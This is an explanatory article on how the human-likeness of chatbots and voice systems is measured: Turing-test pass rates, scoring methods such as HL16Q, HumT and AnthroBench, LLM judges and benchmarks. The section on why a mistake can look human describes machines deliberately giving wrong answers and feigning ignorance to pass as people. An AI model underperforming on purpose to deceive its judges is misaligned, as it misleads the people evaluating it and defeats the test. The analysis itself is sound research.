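| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 (open-weight) | 12% | 10% |
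| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |

None of the nine systems passed, and all fell significantly short of 50%. The editing probably helped them, if anything. The researchers evened out the pauses and volume, and left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't do that. Voice models released since then may do better.

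The scripted recordings help separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Their scripts imitated everyday talk, yet listeners still usually recognised a machine, so the sound of the voice must matter. But the recordings did better than most of the systems that generated their own replies, which suggests that the voice isn't the only problem. The comparison is imperfect because the recordings used different speech software.

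To find out what was wrong, *Human or Machine?* had 36 graduate students in AI rate the conversations on 18 features, without knowing who was speaking. The features fall into five groups.

| Group | Features | How the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic, correct pronunciation, switching languages, vagueness, fillers such as "um", metaphor and hints | Close to people on memory and logic, and good at pronunciation, but too precise and short of fillers |
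| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, sounds that express emotion | Mechanical rhythm, with weak or misplaced stress |
| Bodily traces | Breathing and similar noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent | Few breaths or other small noises |
| Persona | Excessive agreement, written style | Too eager to agree, thank and apologise, and too formal |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice | Below people on both, and worse in the voice |

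The systems generally understood what people said, but their delivery, emotion and persona showed that they were not human. For example, when a speaker mentioned a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might call it "absolutely amazing" and a "fantastic choice".

Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of about two points on a five-point scale. The diagnosis therefore partly reflects how experts expect machines to sound. The pass rates don't have this problem, because they come from the listeners in the game.

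Flaws count as signs of a person in some of the 18 features. Vague wording, self-correction and slurred speech raise the score, while precise answers and very clear pronunciation lower it. This makes sense for a measure of human-likeness, but a customer writing down a confirmation code needs the voice agent to be precise and clear.

### Why a mistake can look human

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, already suggests that a machine should make mistakes to pass as a person. In one of its sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing has the machine make mistakes like this on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would expose it. He also points out that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate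 at sums.

Jones and Bergen's prompts use the same trick. Their best prompt in 2023 told GPT-4 that it was bad at maths, didn't know much and couldn't spell very well. The persona in the three-party test lacked "expansive world knowledge" and wasn't supposed to pretend to have it. The software also deliberately delayed replies by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 30-character reply took around ten seconds to arrive.

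The best 2023 prompt and two others did better when they asked for more spelling and grammar mistakes. One of those two passed 20% of the time with no mistakes and 24% with a few. The other went from 12% with some mistakes to 39% with many, though the 12% comes from only 16 games. In UC San Diego's account of the three-party test, Bergen attributes the models' wins to human-like mistakes rather than displays of knowledge. The persona also changed the models' tone, message length and character, so nobody knows how much the mistakes contributed.

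A calculation with invented numbers shows why mistakes can help. Suppose a judge asks a hard sum that people get right 30% of the time and a machine gets right 99% of the time. Before the answer, the judge thinks the witness is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 people and 100 machines, 30 people and 99 machines would answer correctly, so the chance that a correct answer came from a person is:

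$$P(\text{human} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{30}{30 + 99} \approx 23\%$$

Seventy people and one machine would get it wrong, so for a wrong answer the chance is:

$$P(\text{human} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{70}{70 + 1} \approx 99\%$$

The witness seems much more human after failing to answer a question correctly. Repeated questions make the effect stronger. If the answers are independent, five correct ones in a row would leave only about a 0.3% chance that the witness is a person.

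The effect reverses if the machine is worse at sums than people. The table keeps people's rate at 30% and varies the machine's. The last column shows how human the machine would seem to the judge on average, across its right and wrong answers.

| Machine's accuracy | Chance of "human" after a right answer | After a wrong answer | Average for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 44% | 47% |
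| 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 64% | 45% |
| 99% | 23% | 99% | 24% |

A machine seems more human as it gets better at sums, but only until it matches people's accuracy, which is 30%. Any improvement beyond that makes it easier to recognise as a machine. A machine that can get 99 sums out of 100 right would have to get 70 wrong to have the best chance of passing as a person, so training it only to pass this test would make it worse at arithmetic.

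This assumes the judge knows how often the machine answers correctly during the game, including any deliberate mistakes. If the judge expects the machine to be right 99% of the time and doesn't suspect a trick, the machine has even more reason to answer wrongly, because every wrong answer makes the witness look 99% likely to be human. A judge who believes that chatbots are bad at arithmetic would instead take a wrong answer as a sign of a machine. If people can use a calculator, nearly all of them will be right too, so a correct answer will reveal very little.

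The evidence from real games fits the argument only loosely. In the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for all judges. But those judges chose their own questions and may simply have been better at the game. Voice systems seem to be worse than people at intonation and emotion, so improving those should make the systems seem more human. GPT-4 already spells better than people do, but Kleinberg and colleagues' readers hardly used spelling as a clue, so this did little to make it seem less human.

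The argument also fails when the judge doesn't ask questions that test ability. "How was your weekend?" has no correct answer, so being better at maths makes no difference. Most judges in the three-party test made small talk, so this conflict between competence and human-likeness would have arisen in only a minority of games. The argument also applies only when the judge is trying to work out whether they are talking to a person. Someone who already knows they are talking to a machine may not find a correct answer any less human.

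The human accuracy rate depends on which people the judge has in mind. A pharmacist would almost always know not to combine ibuprofen with warfarin, so a correct answer wouldn't count against a model playing a pharmacist, but it might well expose a model playing a 19-year-old who doesn't know much about anything.

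## How software scores human-likeness

Many judges in the Turing tests wrote that they could "just tell" who was human, but a program needs someone to decide what it should look for. HL16Q, from Hasan and colleagues, combines ratings of 16 traits into one number. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced HumT, which uses a language model's probabilities to measure how human the tone of a text is. AnthroBench counts how often a chatbot shows the 14 behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues listed.

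| | HL16Q | HumT | AnthroBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One finished dialogue | The first 300 characters of a text | Five-turn chats between the chatbot and a simulated user |
| Method | An LLM judge rates 16 traits and a formula combines them | GPT-2 compares a human speaker with a non-human one | Three LLM judges look for 13 behaviours and a program counts pronouns |
| Output | One number | One number | 14 frequencies |
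| Compared with | Who really was human | Labels from four students | Labels from 37 raters, and impressions from 1,101 chatbot users |

### HL16Q: a weighted sum of sixteen traits

Hasan and colleagues started with transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test. They dropped every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 of the 1,116 games. The records show which witness in each game was the person.

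GPT-5 read each pair, decided which witness was the person, and wrote three to five general statements about what made that witness seem human. Many of the 2,735 statements were near-duplicates. Software sorted them into 53 groups, and a language model condensed these into 32 traits.

To score a new dialogue, an LLM judge reads the witness's side and rates each trait from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (clearly present). A formula then combines the ratings. Hasan and colleagues found its weights with logistic regression, a statistical method that looks for the weights that best separate two groups, in this case real people and machines. They kept the 16 traits with the largest weights:

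$$\text{HL16Q} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{16} W_i A_i$$

*A<sub>i</sub>* is the rating for trait *i*, *W<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and *b* is a constant, −2.662. The regression also turns the score into an estimated chance that the speaker is human:

$$P(\text{human}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{HL16Q}}}$$

A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%. The table shows nine of the traits. The other seven have weights between −0.4 and 0.4.

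| Trait | Weight | Effect of raising the rating from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and casual, without over-explaining | 1.37 | +4.1 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.71 | +2.1 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 | +1.4 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 | +0.9 |
| Emoji and playful spellings | −0.25 | −0.7 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 | −0.9 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | −1.3 |
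| Niche cultural references | −0.50 | −1.5 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | −2.2 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the 16 traits were enough to classify 77.1% of dialogues correctly, compared with 77.5% for all 32. Hasan and colleagues tested the formula on games they had not used to fit the weights. The 77.1% figure may still be slightly too high, because GPT-5 had read all 557 games when it proposed the traits.

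Brevity has the most influence on the score. Suppose rewriting a chatbot's replies raises their rating for being brief and casual from 2 to 5, while the other 15 ratings stay the same. The score rises by 3 × 1.37, or about 4.1 points. If the score started at −2, the estimated chance that the speaker is human rises from 12% to 89%.

The 4.1-point gain from being brief and casual is larger than the gap between people and an AI in another setting. Hasan and colleagues applied the score to conversations from a study of cancer care, in which doctors talked either to actors playing patients or to an AI patient. The 73 conversations with actors averaged −1.66 and the 73 with the AI averaged −4.68, a gap of 3.02 points. With a 4.1-point gain, the average AI patient would have scored about −0.6, higher than the average actor.

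The medical test shows that the score can accurately rank dialogues from outside the Turing test. If we picked one conversation with a human actor and one with the AI patient at random, the actor's would score higher about 91% of the time. But the AI patient ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and only 13 people played the human patients. The AI's turns were also longer, averaging 25 words against the actors' 20, so length may explain part of the gap.

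The scores didn't carry over to the medical setting. HL16Q gives a dialogue at the actors' average of −1.66 only a 16% chance of being human. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the change of setting. A lack of typos and lowercase texting seems a likelier reason than their example, the rarity of emoji in medical conversations, because emoji have a negative weight and leaving them out would raise the score. A single HL16Q score means little without scores for real people in the same setting to compare it with.

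### Why natural phrasing lowers the score

GPT-5 proposed every trait as a sign of a person, yet five of the nine in the table lower the score. The most surprising of these is natural, idiomatic phrasing. A regression weight measures how a trait changes the score when all the others stay fixed, so this negative weight doesn't show that people phrase things unnaturally. It may correct for overlap between traits, because someone who is brief and casual will usually be idiomatic too. If the ratings for brief, casual style and idiomatic phrasing both rise by 2, the score still rises by 2 × (1.37 − 0.73), or about 1.3 points.

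Another explanation is that GPT-4.5 and Llama, with their slangy persona, may well have used more playful humour and niche references than the real people did. GPT-5 also picked the wrong witness in 35% of games, so about a third of its statements probably describe what made a machine seem human.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights make individual traits harder to interpret and suggest constraining the weights in future. The problem is worse when developers train a model on the score, because the model could raise its score by phrasing things less naturally.

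The score also differs from perceived human-likeness, because the regression used labels for who was human rather than who seemed human to the judges. A GPT-4.5 conversation was labeled as machine even if it convinced the judge. A high HL16Q score therefore means that a dialogue resembles those of the real people in the test, whom judges often took for machines.

Still, the score seems to follow people's impressions to some extent. Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of side-by-side comparisons after training to raise its score, up from 53.6% before. Of the 55 participants who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity, which fits the formula. But 24 mentioned how natural the conversation was, and the HL16Q trait closest to that has a negative weight.

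None of the 16 traits covers whether an answer is correct. A chatbot might answer the warfarin question better by also explaining which signs of bleeding need urgent care. If the longer answer made the judge lower the brevity rating from 5 to 3, the reply would lose 2.7 points even though it was more useful.

### HumT: "she said" or "it said"

HumT needs no list of traits. It builds on the pronoun method that Ibrahim and colleagues used to analyse how participants described a chatbot, but it can score any text. The program puts "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate how probable each combination is. For a text *s*, the score is:

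$$T(s) = \log \frac{P_{+}(s)}{P_{-}(s)}$$

$$P_{\pm}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{w \in D_{\pm}} P(w + s_{1:300})$$

*D*<sub>+</sub> contains "He said" and "She said", and *D*<sub>−</sub> contains only "It said". The program uses the first 300 characters of the text and averages *n* = 100 calculations to reduce noise. If the two human versions had a combined probability of 3 in a billion and the "It said" version had 2 in a billion, the ratio would be 1.5 and the score would be its natural logarithm, about 0.41. A score below 0 means "It said" was the more probable opening.

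Computer code gets a negative score, while "Hello!", "I'd like to eat healthy" and "You can call me Claude" get high ones. The last example shows that a human tone is different from a human identity, since anyone who knows the name would take the sentence as proof that the speaker is a machine.

Cheng and colleagues checked HumT against the judgments of four students who already knew the project. The students labelled 60 chatbot outputs and 60 web texts as more likely to come from a human-like or a non-human-like source, and they agreed with each other fairly well. Texts that most of them called human-like had significantly higher HumT scores on average. This supports using HumT to compare groups of texts, but it doesn't show how accurate the score is for a single reply.

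HumT also doesn't test whether a person wrote a text. People's answers scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts, but the models' answers generally scored higher than ordinary web text, most of which people wrote. Scores rise with personal pronouns, especially "I", and warm language, and fall with long words, long sentences and numbers, so an encyclopedia article written by a person can score lower than a chatbot's greeting.

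HumT measures something close to familiarity. Cheng and colleagues used the same method to score social closeness, comparing openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In language models' outputs, the closeness score had a correlation of 0.87 with HumT. A similar score for high social status had a correlation of −0.80 with HumT. GPT-2 produced all these scores, so some of the correlation may come from the shared method rather than the language itself.

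Scores also depend on topic. An answer about programming tends to score lower than one about life advice, so Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts when they studied what users prefer. HumT is also limited to English as GPT-2 learned it, and it scores only the first 300 characters, so a friendly sign-off at the end of a long reply has no effect.

### AnthroBench: counting behaviours over several turns

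AnthroBench generates the conversations it scores. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 questions to draw out human-like behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro adapted each question to eight situations, including planning a trip, coping with burnout and making friends with the chatbot. Each of the resulting 960 messages opens a conversation in which Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user and the chatbot replies five times.

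The 14 behaviours fall into four groups:

| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
| Claims of inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validating the user's feelings or opinions, relating to the user's experiences, openly calling the user a friend or partner |

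A simple program counts pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, three LLM judges check every reply against a definition and some examples of what doesn't count. Each judge answers three times, and its most common answer is used. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three judges find it. Testing one chatbot takes 561,600 of these answers. Judges rarely gave different answers between attempts, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one answer per judge would be enough.

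The result is a profile of 14 frequencies instead of a total score. In the original test, four models from 2024 had similar profiles, and relationship-building and first-person pronouns were the most common behaviors. Only first-person pronouns and validation appeared in more than half of each model's replies.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-reply test would have missed them. Human-like behaviour in one reply also made it more likely in the next.

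The choice of simulated user could affect the results, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated parts of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o playing the user, and with simulated users who were either hostile or seeking support. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but the four groups stayed in the same order. AnthroBench therefore seems more reliable for the broad pattern than for exact percentages.

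To check the LLM judges, 37 professional raters looked for the same behaviours in 924 replies, with three raters per reply. The table shows how often the raters agreed with each other, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The last column shows how precisely the judges' combined labels matched the raters' majority, on a scale up to 1.

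| Behaviour | Raters' agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | LLM judges' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Physical movement | 84% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Calling the user a friend or partner | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

People largely agreed on whether a chatbot had claimed a childhood but hardly agreed on whether it had shown empathy. The LLM judges also did worst on empathy, but there was barely a human consensus for them to match. The bottom row shows why raw agreement can mislead. Chatbots almost never called the user a friend or partner, so raters could agree 96% of the time mostly by answering "no".

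AnthroBench treats all 14 behaviours as human-like but doesn't estimate how much each one adds to the impression of human-likeness. The experiment with 1,101 people can't show this either, because the two versions of Gemini differed in every behaviour at once.

A plain count of human-like traits can miss whether a reply is safe, as the warfarin replies show. The friendly but dangerous reply uses "I", claims a personal history and a body, and relates to the user's experience. The friendly and correct reply would probably count only for empathy. The dangerous reply, which could put someone in hospital, would therefore score as more human-like.

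### Whether LLM judges can pick out the person

Hasan and colleagues tested six models before choosing GPT-5 to write the statements that became traits. Each model did the same task as the people in the Turing test, except that it read finished transcripts. The table shows how often each model picked the right witness. It also shows how well the regression separated people from machines using that model's ratings of the 32 traits for only one dialogue at a time.

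| Judge | Picked the human from a pair | Classified correctly from trait ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the live test | 54.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 40.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 38.7% | 70.6% |

The two open-weight models did clearly worse than chance, so they weren't guessing randomly. GPT-OSS-20B was right only 39% of the time. The models presumably detected differences between the witnesses but associated the wrong traits with humans, much as human judges did when they chose GPT-4.5 over a real person.

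The trait ratings support this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B was 24 points behind GPT-5 at picking the human, but the gap was less than four points when a regression used their trait ratings instead. The regression had learned from the correct answers which traits indicated a person, so the model only had to detect them. Researchers could therefore use an open-weight judge if they have labelled conversations from which to learn the regression weights.

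However, accuracy is different from agreement with people. GPT-5 was right about ten percentage points more often than the human judges, so it must have disagreed with them in at least about a tenth of the games. It is better at detecting machines, but not necessarily at measuring how human they seem, because a conversation that fools most people but not GPT-5 is still very human-like.

*BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on role-playing models, compared an LLM judge with people. GPT-4o judged eight qualities of role-play dialogues, including whether each dialogue came from people or from a model. The team checked 100 of these evaluations by hand. GPT-4o matched people's answers 73% of the time on human-likeness and 93% to 99% of the time on the five other qualities with a comparable figure.

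Human-likeness had the lowest agreement on every measure Yu and colleagues used, though one of the numbers looks wrong. They report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74, but kappa can't be higher than the uncorrected agreement on the same answers, which was 0.73. The true kappa may well be lower, and the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

GPT-4o may also have scored its own writing too highly. It judged 67% of its own dialogues to be human, the highest share for any model. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, GPT-4o's share fell to 62%, below the 65.5% for a retrained Qwen2-7B. The margins of error are wide enough that these changes could be due to chance. But when people compared the two models, they preferred the retrained Qwen 71% of the time, and annotators described the retrained models' style as more natural and human-like. All these models are from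 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may score dialogues differently.

### Whether automatic ratings match people's impressions

In a pilot study, *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, researchers built three chatbots and asked users how much each seemed like a person. They compared the answers with a recently proposed automatic measure of anthropomorphism in language models' outputs, and the two were not well aligned. This is only a warning, because three chatbots can be ranked in just six ways and a complete mismatch could easily arise by chance.

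Wang, Yang and colleagues offer a reason for such mismatches in *HumanLLM*, a paper at the July 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that an LLM judge limited to one overall rating confuses behaving like a human with behaving well.

One benchmark tests whether models can imitate 244 patterns from psychology, including personality traits and common quirks of thinking such as the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. Each scenario gives its characters two to five patterns, which may conflict. For example, an assertive person who feels watched might sound confident while privately worrying about the audience.

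GPT-5-mini scores the results with checklists. Each pattern has 12 to 15 items, and another two to six cover how a particular character should behave in a particular scenario. An item earns +1 if the character shows the behaviour, 0 if the behaviour doesn't appear and −1 if the character does the opposite. The average becomes a percentage between −100 and 100.

Three human experts assessed 100 scenarios with the same checklists. The experts and GPT-5-mini also gave each scenario overall ratings from 0 to 100 for anthropomorphism and for how faithfully the model played its character.

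| Measure | Experts' average | GPT-5-mini's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall anthropomorphism | 84.6 | 53.8 | 0.43 |
| Overall faithfulness to the character | 83.1 | 65.4 | 0.61 |
| Checklist for single patterns | 38.4 | 37.8 | 0.90 |
| Checklist for patterns in combination | 72.1 | 75.8 | 0.88 |

The low correlation is a bigger problem than the 31-point gap, because it means GPT-5-mini's scores often ranked the dialogues' human-likeness differently from the experts' scores. A judge that was always 31 points too strict would still put the dialogues in the right order.

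In one scenario, a character defensively blamed another group for a failure, as people often do. The judge gave the character an overall rating of 5 out of 100, citing a lack of empathy. But the character received credit for accurate imitation on the checklist, which has items such as whether the character blames outside factors.

Wang and colleagues call this normative confounding. It can also make an LLM judge wrong about ordinary chatbots. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment, readers found GPT-4o's texts less human when it tried to show empathy, and voice systems that were too eager to agree sounded like machines. A judge that equates empathy with human-likeness could give higher ratings to the replies that people find artificial.

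Specific questions seem to help in other settings too. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers on five aspects of role-play were much closer to people's when it answered multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, with reasoning, than when it gave a score. But its answers agreed with people's least on human-likeness, even though it judged that with a human-or-model question, so a simple answer format isn't enough if the question asks for an overall impression.

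The checklists avoid the problem by measuring whether a character displayed the listed behaviours. The correlation of 0.90 shows that GPT-5-mini and the experts agree on this, but it doesn't show that characters who display the behaviours seem more like real people. *AnthroDial* (2026), a benchmark for models that socialise on their own, makes the related point about such tests that a model can portray a set character faithfully without behaving like a real person in continuous social interaction.

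With that caveat, the benchmark gives a fairly recent comparison of how well models imitate human psychology:

| Model | Single patterns | Patterns in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 26.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 23.3% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 22.2% | 65.1% |
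| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 18.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.5% | 43.4% |

The two best models and the worst are all proprietary, and GPT-5 ranked below an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-5 follows role-play instructions too literally, which makes its characters shallow. The test may also favour some model families, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios and the checklist of expected behaviours, and the top two models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer Gemini. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini as the judge to avoid favouring Gemini, but that doesn't remove any bias already in the checklist.

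## How human-likeness relates to qualification and task success across models

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that the best models, being better at hard tasks such as imitating a person, will seem the most human. Researchers started comparing human-likeness with other qualities before ChatGPT, when most chatbots were built only for conversation, so they compared it with whether replies made sense and whether people enjoyed the chat.

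### Early chatbots

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot trained on social media conversations. Crowd workers judged whether each reply was sensible and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific. A chatbot's score was the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies.

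In a separate run, crowd workers judged whether replies looked like something a human might write. The sensible-and-specific score accounted for 96% of the variation in human-likeness between systems. So for chatbots of that time, more sensible and specific replies also seemed more human. But the comparison ranged from poor chatbots to real people, and many measures of quality would rise together over such a wide range.

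Sensibleness alone was a poor measure of conversational quality. Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. But none of the simple bot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were, so DialoGPT had the higher combined score, 51% to 35%.

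Sensibleness works like a qualification rate, and the simple bot shows that a system can qualify without being useful. If someone asked it about warfarin and ibuprofen, it would reply "I don't know", which makes sense and contains no dangerous advice but doesn't help the person asking.

The combined score also leaves out some of what people mean by human-like. XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, scored only 31%, although the volunteers who talked to it said it showed empathy and personality.

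*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) had already measured human-likeness and enjoyment separately. The researchers made 28 versions of a chatbot by changing how much it repeated itself, how rare its words were, how closely it stuck to the other person's last message and how often it asked questions. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns, then rated how much they enjoyed the chat, how much sense the chatbot made, and whether they thought it was a bot or a human, from 1 ("definitely a bot") to 4 ("definitely a human").

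Each version of the chatbot also had a persona, a short list of facts about its character. After the chat, the worker saw two personas and picked the one the chatbot had been playing. Of the study's measures, this one comes closest to a task with a correct outcome.

| Version | Enjoyment (1 to 4) | Humanness (1 to 4) | Made sense (1 to 4) | Workers picked the right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
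| Real people | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.84 | 92% |
| Most enjoyed: asks many questions | 3.07 | 2.42 | 3.53 | 80% |
| Most human-like: strict limits on repetition | 3.01 | 2.73 | 3.73 | 82% |
| Pushed towards very rare words | 2.40 | 1.86 | 2.91 | 92% |
| Standard version with no adjustments | 2.35 | 1.81 | 3.40 | 77% |

The version workers enjoyed most came within 0.24 points of real people on enjoyment but was almost a full point behind on humanness. It asked a question in about 66% of its messages, compared with 29% for people, so workers enjoyed a version that asked questions more often than people do. See and colleagues conclude that humanness and engagingness are "very different".

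That conclusion is right about how far the chatbots were from people, but less accurate about how they ranked against each other. Across the 28 versions, average humanness correlates at 0.94 with enjoyment. Much of that correlation comes from badly broken versions that did poorly on everything. Among the 20 versions that scored above 2.7 for enjoyment, it falls to about 0.5, and some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the ratings.

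Humanness also correlates strongly with making sense (0.82), but its correlation with conveying the right persona is only 0.25, too weak to rule out chance. The version that used very rare words conveyed its persona as well as real people did, yet seemed almost as robotic as the standard version. In this study, human-likeness was related to how pleasant and coherent the conversation was, but hardly at all to conveying the persona, the only outcome with a right answer. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), a later paper from Facebook, also tested humanness and engagingness separately.

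### Imitation and accuracy

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* makes the broader claim, in its abstract, that the ability to imitate people had "minimal correlation with conventional AI performance metrics". Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard first released the work in 2022. The 2025 version reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, including conversation, word association and describing pictures.

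The direct evidence that human-likeness can diverge from task quality comes only from picture captions. The researchers compared judges' verdicts with BLEU and CIDEr, two standard scores that measure how much a caption overlaps with captions written by people. The model GIT had a higher caption score than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator and passed as human 63% of the time. The comparison covered nine captioning models, too few to establish a general rule. In another task, naming the objects in a picture, the best imitator also had excellent accuracy scores. Human-likeness and task quality may also diverge in conversation, but this study didn't test that.

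The conversation results include one sign that newer models aren't always better imitators. When two copies of Blenderbot, an older Facebook chatbot, talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, slightly above the 64% for two real people. The newer ChatGPT-3.5 was a slightly worse imitator overall. But Blenderbot's advantage depended on its partner, since its figure fell to 49% when it talked to a person.

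The paper also gives an example of a human-like mistake. If a dog in a picture is so well hidden that people take it for a wolf, a model that answers "wolf" is wrong but imitates people perfectly.

Meeting safety requirements can also reveal that a model is a machine. In a small live test with GPT-3.5, judges identified the machine in all ten conversations, and the researchers list its refusals to answer unsafe questions as one possible reason. When they repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and turned off its safeguards, judges made mistakes, but the change of model could also explain this.

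### AnthroDial: a gate and ten dimensions

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compares current models in more detail. Its benchmark, AnthroDial, tests whether a model can chat like a plausible person in Chinese private messages. Each of its 50 scenarios has two characters, and every model plays each character once, which makes 100 conversations per model. The same partner model plays the other character for every system tested.

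The tested model receives its character's biography, relationship with the other person and memories of them, along with the current time in the story. It then decides what to write, how long to wait before sending it, and when to stay silent or end the chat. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, judges the results.

A conversation first has to pass a validity gate. It scores zero if the model does any of the following:

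- reveals that it is an AI
- claims to send a photo, file or voice message in a text-only chat
- claims to be in the same place as someone who is far away
- contradicts basic facts about its character
- repeats an earlier message exactly
- gives dangerous or illegal advice
- produces output in the wrong format

The judge then scores valid conversations on ten dimensions. It scores the first five for every message, based on that message and the five preceding messages, and the other five once for the whole conversation.

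| Judged on | Dimension | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | Naturalness | 13 | Casual style, no formal connecting words, no assistant-like tone |
| Each message | Concision | 9 | Suitable length, no over-explaining |
| Each message | Persona | 14 | Language that fits the character's age, job and personality |
| Each message | Limits of knowledge | 8 | No excess expertise, natural uncertainty about weak topics |
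| Each message | Rhythm | 8 | A plausible number, order and pace of messages |
| Whole conversation | Consistency | 14 | No repeated questions, facts that stay the same |
| Whole conversation | Fit with the situation | 10 | Suitable tone, awareness of time, place and relationship |
| Whole conversation | Emotional fit | 11 | Notices feelings, comforts before solving when needed |
| Whole conversation | Initiative | 9 | Asks, shares, suggests or changes the topic |
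| Whole conversation | Shape of the conversation | 4 | A natural start, contributions from both sides, some development |

Each dimension is a short list of yes-or-no checks, and its score is the share that passed. The weights combine these into an average score for messages, *S*<sub>turn</sub>, and a score for the whole conversation, *S*<sub>dialogue</sub>. The final score is:

$$S = 100 \times (0.5\,S_{\text{turn}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{dialogue}})$$

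Song and colleagues also report a demanding qualification rate called strict acceptance, the share of valid conversations that passed every check, both on each message and on the conversation as a whole. If a model sends ten messages and its only mistake is a formal connecting word that fails one of the five naturalness checks, that message scores 0.95 instead of 1. The final score is still 99.75 out of 100, but the conversation fails strict acceptance.

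A model that sends more messages has more chances to fail. If a model passes all the checks on 80% of its messages and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 33% chance of sending five clean messages in a row and an 11% chance of sending ten.

### Results for twelve systems

The table shows 12 of the 16 systems that Song and colleagues tested. The other four were versions of Qwen models that they had trained for this kind of conversation. Some models appear twice because they ran both with and without "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it replies. Models listed without a mode ran without thinking.

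| System | Weights | Strict acceptance | Whole-conversation acceptance | Average message score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Proprietary | 32% | 87% | 96.1 (5) |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 25% | 90% | 94.6 (9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 22% | 71% | 96.5 (4) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | Open | 18% | 60% | 98.1 (1) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | Open | 16% | 74% | 94.6 (8) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no thinking | Open | 12.12% | 44.44% | 97.9 (2) |
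| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 10% | 52% | 97.0 (3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | Open | 7.29% | 32.29% | 96.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no thinking | Open | 6.59% | 36.26% | 95.1 (7) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, thinking | Open | 3.03% | 36.36% | 93.4 (11) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | Open | 1% | 18% | 93.7 (10) |
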